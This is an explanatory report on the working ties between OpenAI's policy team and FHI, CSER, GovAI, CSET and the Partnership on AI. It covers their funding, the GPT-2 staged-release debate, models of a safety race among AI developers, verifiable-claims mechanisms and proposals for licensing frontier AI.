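# How OpenAI's policy team worked with FHI, CSER, GovAI, CSET and the Partnership on AI

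## What were the five organisations, and how was each tied to OpenAI?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Most of its early staff built AI systems, but a few studied what those systems might do to society and who should set limits on them. This work is now called AI governance, which means studying and making the rules, norms and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. The field was tiny in 2017, and OpenAI's policy team often wrote about it with people from the same few outside organisations.

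The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and later left the university. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is at Cambridge, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is at Georgetown University in Washington. The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that large technology companies set up in 2016. OpenAI was a member only of PAI. Its ties to the other four were through co-authors, former colleagues and, in CSET's case, a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board.

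The policy team grew from one hire, Jack Clark, a technology journalist who left Bloomberg in 2016 to handle strategy and communications at OpenAI. By early 2019 he was OpenAI's policy director. Miles Brundage came from FHI in 2018 and later led the team's research. The team wrote papers, spoke to governments and advised colleagues on how to release new models. Clark left at the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic, a rival company. Brundage stayed until October 2024, when OpenAI also disbanded his last team, which had worked on how ready the company and the world were for human-level AI.

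| Body | Founded | Home | Main funders | Tie to OpenAI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | University of Oxford | Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy | Informal: co-authors and a shared membership of PAI | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| CSER | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Private donors and research grants | Informal: co-authors | Part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023 |
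| GovAI | 2018, from groups begun in 2016 and 2017 | Oxford until 2021; now an independent non-profit in London | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Informal: co-authors, and OpenAI staff among its affiliates | Active, with about 40 staff at the end of 2025 |
| CSET | 2019 | Georgetown University | Open Philanthropy | Indirect: a CSET researcher on OpenAI's board, 2021–23 | Active, under an interim director early in 2026 |
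| PAI | 2016 | Independent non-profit in San Francisco | Technology companies and foundations | Formal: OpenAI is a partner and had a board seat from January 2017 | Active |

### The Oxford and Cambridge family

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study what he and his colleagues called big-picture questions for human civilisation, above all the risk of human extinction. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its life, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, when it closed. Sandberg (2024) says the institute began with a three-year term and money from James Martin, the donor behind what is now the Oxford Martin School. For the first few years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement.

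AI became more prominent at FHI after 2009, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing outgrew the rest. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and the chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. The book's success brought in far more money, and FHI's staff had grown to about 40 just before the pandemic.

CSER came out of the same circle. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, founded it in 2012 to study threats to human survival, including AI. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. Sandberg credits him with making the new centre a reality, and describes FHI and CSER as sibling institutes that shared a core subject but developed in their own directions. A second Cambridge body, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence,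 opened in 2016 and is easy to confuse with CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh now runs a programme there and sits on GovAI's board.

GovAI dates its founding to 2018, under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, but traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program that Dafoe started at FHI in 2017. Its director counted from 2016 when he marked the tenth anniversary. The group became FHI's largest team. Its researchers study how companies should develop AI responsibly, how governments should regulate it and what countries could agree on.

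GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg writes that the group wanted to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI's announcement at the time, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a more specific reason. Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the university would not let him hold both jobs, and GovAI's standing as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. The announcement also mentions lower administrative overhead as an attraction, so the accounts can both be true. But Sandberg was writing after three more years of quarrels with the faculty, whereas GovAI gave its account as the events happened. The DeepMind job looks like the trigger, with the bureaucracy as a reason not to fight to stay.

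GovAI did not become fully independent when it left Oxford. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same Oxford building, was its first legal sponsor, and for a time GovAI answered to the trustees of a related charity, Effective Ventures. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to London that April and spent $11.9 million over the year, almost twice as much as in 2024.

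The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and the lead researchers and many of the junior ones left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who wrote his history of FHI as an insider, blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

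### CSET in Washington

Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, founded CSET at Georgetown in January 2019 to advise policymakers on the security implications of new technology, starting with AI. Its analysts write about computer chips, skilled workers, China's research programmes and the risks of AI. CSET staff wrote papers with OpenAI's policy team, and one of them, Helen Toner, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. By early 2026 she was CSET's interim executive director.

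### The Partnership on AI, which OpenAI did not found

OpenAI was not a founder of PAI, though lists of founders often include it; it joined a few months after the launch. Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the partnership on 28 September 2016. They said it would aim to improve public understanding of AI and work out best practices for the field, and would not lobby governments. IBM's press release for the launch, reprinted by TelecomTV in *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), does not mention OpenAI. The founders said they were in talks with the Allen Institute, a non-profit AI laboratory, and AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, and expected more participants soon. The day after the announcement, The Register (2016) called OpenAI "conspicuous for its absence".

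OpenAI's tie to the Partnership on AI (PAI) began with PAI's first full board. The founders had planned ten seats, according to Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, but Apple's arrival as a sixth corporate member raised the number to twelve. PAI's statement of 27 January 2017, which MacDailyNews reprinted in *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), named six company trustees and six independent trustees, all with equal votes. One of the independents was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and later the head of Anthropic. The other five were two academics and one person each from the MacArthur Foundation, a think tank and the American Civil Liberties Union.

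The statement gave no separate date for OpenAI's membership. Tom's Hardware, in *Apple, OpenAI Join 'Partnership On AI' Consortium*, took the news to mean that OpenAI had joined along with Apple. That is consistent with Partnership on AI's announcement of 22 new members on 16 May 2017, which described OpenAI as one of three existing non-profit partners. The new members included FHI and the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, but not CSER. From that day, OpenAI and FHI belonged to the same association.

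PAI counted Amodei among the independents because OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017. But OpenAI was also a laboratory working on the same technology as the companies on the board, and Ravipati noted in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among its supporters. Microsoft and Amazon also had their own trustees, so the half of the board meant to balance the companies included someone from an AI developer that two of those companies backed. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and PAI now lists OpenAI under industry on its website.

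OpenAI is still a partner. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists it as a member, along with Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and more than 130 other organisations. GovAI, CSER and CSET are not on the list.

### One funder in common

Most of the academic side of this network relied on one funder, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and Sandberg calls it the institute's most important funder. The second grant was the largest that Oxford's Philosophy Faculty had ever received, but a large part of the money went unspent because the faculty limited hiring.

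In 2019, Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million over five years to launch CSET. It had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The next largest source listed there, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given a little over $600,000.

Open Philanthropy also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, spread over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was large for a young non-profit, but it mattered little to OpenAI's finances after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. FHI, CSET and GovAI had no comparable second funder.

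Researchers who criticised or advised OpenAI often depended on grants from a donor that had also funded OpenAI and, for a time, helped to govern it. The grants do not show that OpenAI paid its outside co-authors. A grant-maker with a view about which problems matter will tend to fund people who share it, wherever they work. That could explain much of the agreement between OpenAI's policy staff and their co-authors without any pressure from the company.

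### Who takes money from AI companies?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) takes money from companies by design. In 2025 companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropy supplied 47%. The six companies on its first board gave it multi-year grants at the start, and every for-profit partner now contributes money every year. OpenAI pays too if PAI treats it like its other industry members.

PAI has some protection against corporate influence. Under the rules in its *Transparency and Governance*, PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support, which a donor cannot tie to a particular project. The board must have equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and it does not decide the findings of individual projects. These rules make it hard for a company to buy a favourable report, but they do less to protect PAI from a company that stops giving because it is unhappy with PAI's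 work.

GovAI, by contrast, told readers when it left Oxford that it did not currently accept funding from private companies. Under its published policy, GovAI "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations" and will refuse any gift it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work. The policy page still names Effective Ventures as GovAI's sponsor, so the wording is some years old, but GovAI's account of its 2025 funding is consistent with it. That account lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many donors on two giving websites, but no AI company.

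The word "currently" weakens the policy. One reader of GovAI's announcement pointed out that the prospect of company money later could affect what researchers write now, and asked for a lasting ban. The same reader was more worried that Dafoe would keep helping to lead GovAI while working for DeepMind. A rule on donations does not cover that kind of tie, or the advice GovAI gives to AI companies. GovAI says that helping those companies design their safety frameworks was one focus of its work in 2025.

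None of the main grants in Sandberg's history of FHI came from an AI company. FHI did take money from Amlin, a reinsurer, which paid it £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for joint research on risk models. That was about a fifth of FHI's funding up to that point. CSER and CSET also began with philanthropic money, including support from Tallinn for CSER and from Open Philanthropy for CSET.

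## How did their joint work on misuse change the debate over publishing AI research?

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met at Oxford for two days to discuss how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. A year later, 26 authors from 14 institutions published a report that grew out of the meeting, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). It covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and left out accidents, job losses and the danger that competing developers would cut corners on safety.

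Three of the authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, the lead author, was still at FHI, and Shahar Avin was at CSER. Helen Toner, then at Open Philanthropy, was also an author, as were Allan Dafoe and several of his FHI colleagues. Peter Eckersley came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

The authors divided the threats into three domains. Digital security covered cyberattacks, including automated phishing. Physical security covered attacks with drones and attacks on machines such as self-driving cars. Political security covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. The authors worried most about these political threats in authoritarian states. They argued that in all three domains, AI can do work that used to need skilled people, which makes attacks cheaper and lets more people carry them out.

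Their four main recommendations were mild. They urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to work on. They also urged the field to borrow good practices from areas such as computer security and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

The contentious passage was in a list of topics for further research. AI researchers normally put their papers and code online for anyone to use. Brundage and colleagues asked whether they should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons. The possible mechanisms they listed included assessing risks before publication, sharing only with trusted groups, and "central access", where customers use a system through its provider without getting the technical details. They did not endorse any of these, and they warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when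 the real motive was commercial.

### The staged release of GPT-2

A year later, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote far more coherent text than earlier ones, but released only a small version. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Clark, Brundage, Amodei and four colleagues warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. They called withholding the larger versions an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May, OpenAI announced that it would publish the larger versions one at a time and study misuse in between, which it called staged release.

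| Date in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a model-sharing agreement and a first report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text and a final report |

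Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures appear in accounts of the release.

In August, OpenAI named four research partners, none of them from the Oxford, Cambridge or Georgetown groups. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its text. The partners needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

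OpenAI reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gain over the 774-million-parameter version as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

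OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence about whether the caution was necessary, because OpenAI was withholding the full model for most of that time.

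### Did the 2018 report lead to the decision?

The best evidence on this question comes from Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. GovAI hosts the thesis on its website, so it has some connection to the network it describes. But Shevlane interviewed both people who designed the staged release and people who tried to undo it.

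Some of the people who wrote the report also worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 decision or its announcement. One of the report's authors, by then at OpenAI, told Shevlane that when it came to publication norms "talk is cheap" and that acting was harder. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the report's lead author had been heavily involved in the decision. Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, who also co-wrote the report, commented on drafts of the announcement.

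The interviews also point to causes that had little to do with the report. Some OpenAI staff were already worried about open publishing when the report came out. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described colleagues experimenting with GPT-2 and becoming more alarmed as it improved. Cameron had used it to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. Some people urged OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018.

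In January 2019, Google researchers listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar technique. Cameron and others wanted to frame the debate before Google did. They also saw the decision as partly symbolic, because they believed laboratories had to change their publication habits while the stakes were low to be ready when they rose.

The 2018 report contributed to OpenAI's decision on GPT-2. But OpenAI's staff had helped write the report, and its lead author then joined them, so this was not a case of outside academics persuading a reluctant company. The report gave the staff a vocabulary and a question they had already thought through. They acted when they did because of the model itself and the prospect that Google would move first. The final report on GPT-2 does not list the 2018 report among its references.

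### Would other laboratories wait?

Staged release works only if others who can build the same model also hold it back, and several did. Hugging Face, known for sharing its models openly, said it would not release a bigger version until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought the risk was overstated.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full model and planned to publish it, which would have undercut the delay. He had used free computing from Google that he valued at about $43,000. Clark called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, changed Leahy's mind by arguing that GPT-2 itself would probably do little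 harm, but that AI researchers needed to get into the habit of letting each other be cautious before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy kept his model private, and it later turned out to be weaker than he had thought.

Other researchers did not wait to release similar models. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a rough equivalent of the full model, also using free computing from Google. In September, researchers at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. They had talked to PAI staff about the release, but not to OpenAI's policy team.

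Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could download something similar to the full GPT-2. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish its own in November. Later staged releases could fail much faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer first offered access online. Its weights, the files needed to run it, leaked 12 days later.

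### The critics

Many language researchers disliked the decision from the start. Some thought GPT-2 was an ordinary step forward and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Matt Gardner, whose tweets appear in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, complained that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of. Howard guessed that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000, and worried that this would stop small research groups but not a government running a disinformation campaign.

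The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose name was on the 2018 report, also objected. It wanted academics to have full access to the model, but did not insist that OpenAI publish everything at once and left open whether withholding it from the public was right. It said that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a proper risk assessment, and feared that other companies would treat the decision as permission to keep their research secret.

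EFF's sharpest criticism was of OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes once the maker has had time to fix it. EFF pointed out that no company could issue a fix for convincing fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had recommended borrowing practices from computer security "where applicable", and EFF argued that this one did not apply.

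OpenAI responded mostly by changing its release plan. Clark had already tweeted that part of the idea was to start a conversation about better approaches. In May, OpenAI committed to a staged release and began sharing the larger models with outside researchers, and by November it had published everything EFF had wanted academics to have. But OpenAI chose its partners itself, so it left largely unanswered EFF's other complaint, that one company should not judge the effects of its own work. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a large group of mostly Stanford researchers suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

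### The dinner and the Partnership's recommendations

OpenAI also took the argument to PAI. In early March 2019 the two organisations hosted a dinner, which Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* Eckersley had represented EFF on the 2018 report but was by then writing for PAI.

The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, including its paper, code, data and trained model. The cases included video generation, software that finds security flaws, and models that could hold a conversation. Many guests thought it was easier to prevent harm when designing a project than after finishing it. They also doubted that one laboratory could keep a discovery secret for long, so it made more sense to ask what a delay might achieve.

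A survey of 20 researchers afterwards found three camps. One thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. All three agreed that any restrictions on publication should follow common rules instead of each organisation inventing its own. The hosts called the sample unscientific, and the survey cannot show how common each view was among AI researchers.

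PAI and OpenAI then began a project on publication norms, and in May 2021 PAI published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work, including its possible harms, and to normalize discussing those harms. It asked research leaders to look for harms earlier in a project and to praise staff who found them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for judging papers by their risks.

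These recommendations covered procedure, not when a laboratory should withhold a model, so people from all three camps could accept them. Some of the procedures were already in use. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had introduced broader impact statements in 2020. Shevlane thought researchers had a fair complaint about those statements, because a single paper is often too small a step to connect with a particular harm.

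In 2020, OpenAI turned to another of the 2018 report's ideas by offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online service while keeping the model itself private. This let OpenAI cut off abusive users, but it also gave the company a product to sell. The two motives are difficult to separate, which is the problem the 2018 report had warned about.

### The 2025 argument over what GPT-2 had meant

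In a March 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI said it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's abilities seemed to warrant. It now preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems gradually and learning from their use.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI five months earlier, accused the company on X of rewriting history. He said the GPT-2 release was iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also objected to the idea that people must prove an imminent danger before a company takes precautions.

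The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement dealt with spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a sudden jump to human-level AI. His account slightly oversimplifies, though, because the February announcement did not promise any further stages. OpenAI also had a point about being cautious with the future in mind, since its staff had told Shevlane they were partly preparing for more powerful models. But one can prepare for rapid progress without believing in a sudden jump.

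### Forecasting propaganda

OpenAI's policy researchers returned to fake text with CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied abuse of online platforms. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) used existing research and an October 2021 workshop to examine how language models might change covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The 23 workshop participants they named included Brundage and Avin, Claire Leibowicz of PAI, and Leahy, who had nearly published his copy of GPT-2.

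They expected models to make propaganda cheaper, which would attract new groups and let existing ones produce more. They also thought the text might become more persuasive and harder to spot, because propagandists would no longer need to keep pasting the same message.

Goldstein and colleagues organised possible defences around four points at which someone could interrupt a campaign:

- **Building the model:** developers could make models more factual, or governments could restrict access to advanced chips.
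- **Getting access to it:** companies could limit who uses their models, and developers could agree on norms for release.
- **Spreading the text:** social media platforms could work with AI companies to identify it, or require proof that an account belongs to a person.
- **Influencing readers:** schools could teach media literacy, and companies could offer tools that help people judge what they read.

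They considered whether each defence was technically possible, whether people would accept it, what harm it might do and how much it would help. They found no single solution. Limits on access, for instance, would not help much if a propagandist could download a similar model elsewhere, as the Brown students had already shown with GPT-2.

Later evidence supports the forecast about cost better than the fear of mass persuasion. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models. None appeared to have gained a much larger audience by using them. But an experiment that Goldstein and others published the same year found that GPT-3's propaganda could be almost as persuasive as real foreign propaganda. About 24% of Americans who read no propaganda agreed with the claims tested, compared with 47% who read the real propaganda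 and 44% who read GPT-3's. In 2025, researchers led by Morgan Wack studied a website with links to Russia that had started using OpenAI's models. After the change, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them just as persuasive as before.

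## How did their joint work move from voluntary cooperation to audits and regulation?

OpenAI could hold back GPT-2 only until somebody else released something similar. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), FHI researchers Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already mathematically modelled a more dangerous version of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each can get there sooner by skimping on safety.

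Each team in the model has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so when enmity is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

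Suppose there are two teams, the maximum skill is 2, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. A win is worth the team's safety level, s, so the cut gains it 0.5 × s. The cut hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.5. Because s is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams take full precautions.

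With five teams, each would have won anyway only one time in five, so the expected loss from the same cut falls to 0.2, while the gain is still 0.5 × s. The teams keep cutting until s reaches 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Each team has less reason to be careful in a crowded race because it is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
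|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of skill levels makes disaster more likely because teams can see when they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have any chance of winning. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. In this example, a lead of 0.25 over the next team means a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% risk of disaster.

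Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When teams are less hostile and skill matters little, it can be safer for each team to know every team's skill than to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. The model has no customers, courts or regulators, and it assumes that safety always costs speed, so its percentages are not forecasts. As remedies, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

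### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a similar promise in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018. It said it was worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

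In FHI's model, the clause would remove one team from the race and reduce the enmity between the others. This resemblance does not show that the model influenced the clause. OpenAI said that people inside and outside the company had commented on the Charter, but it did not name them or cite the model. The clause also left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values and was close enough for the clause to apply.

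OpenAI still cited the clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its 2023 account of how it would approach more powerful systems. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had left the clause out of a new set of principles. The original Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

The year after the Charter, three OpenAI researchers drew on FHI's model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They cited the model's journal version for the idea of a "race to the bottom" on safety, and quoted the Charter clause as a way to avoid one. They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners.

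For example, suppose two companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 4 and the careful one earns nothing. Each company then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. A fine of 2 for carelessness makes being careful the better choice, because a careless company now earns 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival and loses 1 against a careless one.

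Askell and colleagues identified five things that make companies more likely to cooperate: trusting others to cooperate, gaining more when everyone does, losing little by being careful alone, gaining little by exploiting a careful rival, and suffering more when everyone is careless. They proposed correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies for meeting safety standards.

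"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" made a case for voluntary cooperation that also contained an argument for regulation. It asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Its most plausible answer was that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. It also compared two schemes in which an industry regulates itself. The American nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

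Askell and colleagues admitted that being first in AI might bring little advantage, which would give companies less reason to race. They also wanted companies to be more open about their intentions and actions, whereas in FHI's model, knowledge of rivals was dangerous. The two positions are compatible if companies can prove how careful they are without revealing how close they are to success.

### Ten ways to check a developer's claims

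In April 2019, some of the same people held a workshop on how AI developers could back up what they say about their systems. A year later, 59 authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that built on the workshop. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI led the report with Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge and Jasmine Wang, who was at the Canadian institute Mila but had done part of the work at OpenAI. The other authors included researchers from FHI, CSET and PAI.

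More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the organisations followed them. Brundage and colleagues wanted "verifiable claims", meaning statements that evidence could show to be probably true or false. They recommended ten mechanisms for producing that evidence.

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund it |
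| Institutions | Red teaming | Run exercises to find risks, and share methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Try paying people who find flaws |
| Institutions | Incident sharing | Tell others more about what goes wrong |
| Software | Audit trails | Write requirements for safety-critical systems |
| Software | Interpretability | Fund research on how models work, to help auditors |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Develop and share tools, and measure their performance |
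| Hardware | Secure hardware | Build security features into AI chips |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Measure one project in detail and report how widely the method could apply |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Increase government funding so that they can check industry's claims |

A developer may have good reasons to keep its code, its users' data or a dangerous capability private, but the same secrecy can hide bad practice. Third-party auditing was meant to solve this problem by letting an auditor see the private material, check the developer's claims against it and publish a conclusion. The authors recommended only a task force, and were unsure who should pay for audits or whether auditors should need licences. They said private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it.

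Red teaming means having people attack a system, as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses. A company can organise it more easily than an audit because it can use its own staff and keep the results private, but this also makes red teaming weaker evidence for outsiders. Announcing a red team proves very little unless others can see what the team did and what changed afterwards.

The most unusual proposal was for at least one laboratory to measure exactly how much computing power a single project had used, so that outsiders could compare developers' claims about their resources. But computing power is also a clue to how capable a developer's models are. Openness about good conduct therefore conflicts with the warning drawn from FHI's model, because the same figure can reassure the public and show a rival that it is falling behind.

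When OpenAI announced the report, it said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms, but did not say which or when. It later recruited outside experts for red teaming. In 2023 it also opened a bounty programme for security flaws, a standard practice in computer security. The programme at first excluded harmful or false answers from OpenAI's models, and so left out most of what the 2020 report described as bias and safety bounties.

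Oxford also took credit for the report in its submission to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, which helps decide how much public money British universities receive. The university attributed the work to FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage". But Brundage signed the report as an OpenAI employee, and according to the same submission, his employment at FHI ended in August 2018, eight months before the workshop.

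Oxford had some claim to the report, since five co-authors gave FHI as their affiliation and Brundage may have brought ideas with him. But the submission is poor evidence that Oxford influenced OpenAI, because the person named in it as leading the work was on OpenAI's staff. Oxford was rewarded for its impact, so it had a reason to describe that person as its own. If both institutions count the report as theirs, anyone adding up their influence will count it twice.

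### From voluntary checks to licences

By 2023, several of these authors thought voluntary measures were not enough. Markus Anderljung of GovAI led *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), whose authors included Brundage, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, Avin of CSER, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

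Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release. Developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm. A model can also spread quickly if its developer publishes it or someone steals it. They therefore thought rules should cover a model's development as well as its use.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that governments and experts set safety standards, that developers register with regulators and report to them, and that there be a way to ensure developers comply. The first standards would require developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it afterwards. Regulators could enforce the standards with penalties. A stronger option was to require a licence to release a frontier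 model, and perhaps to build one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency two months earlier. Critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that only they could afford to follow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that licensing would concentrate the industry and become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Jeremy Howard, who had also criticised the GPT-2 decision, responded directly to Anderljung and colleagues. He thought controls on building models would give dangerous power to the few organisations allowed to have the models, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead.

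Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned that companies could capture their regulators. Howard's alternative does not deal with the risk that someone steals a model and uses it in an attack before any regulator can act. But Anderljung and colleagues did not show that a licensing agency could recognise a dangerous model in time either, and staff at companies likely to receive licences are not the best people to judge whether licences are fair.

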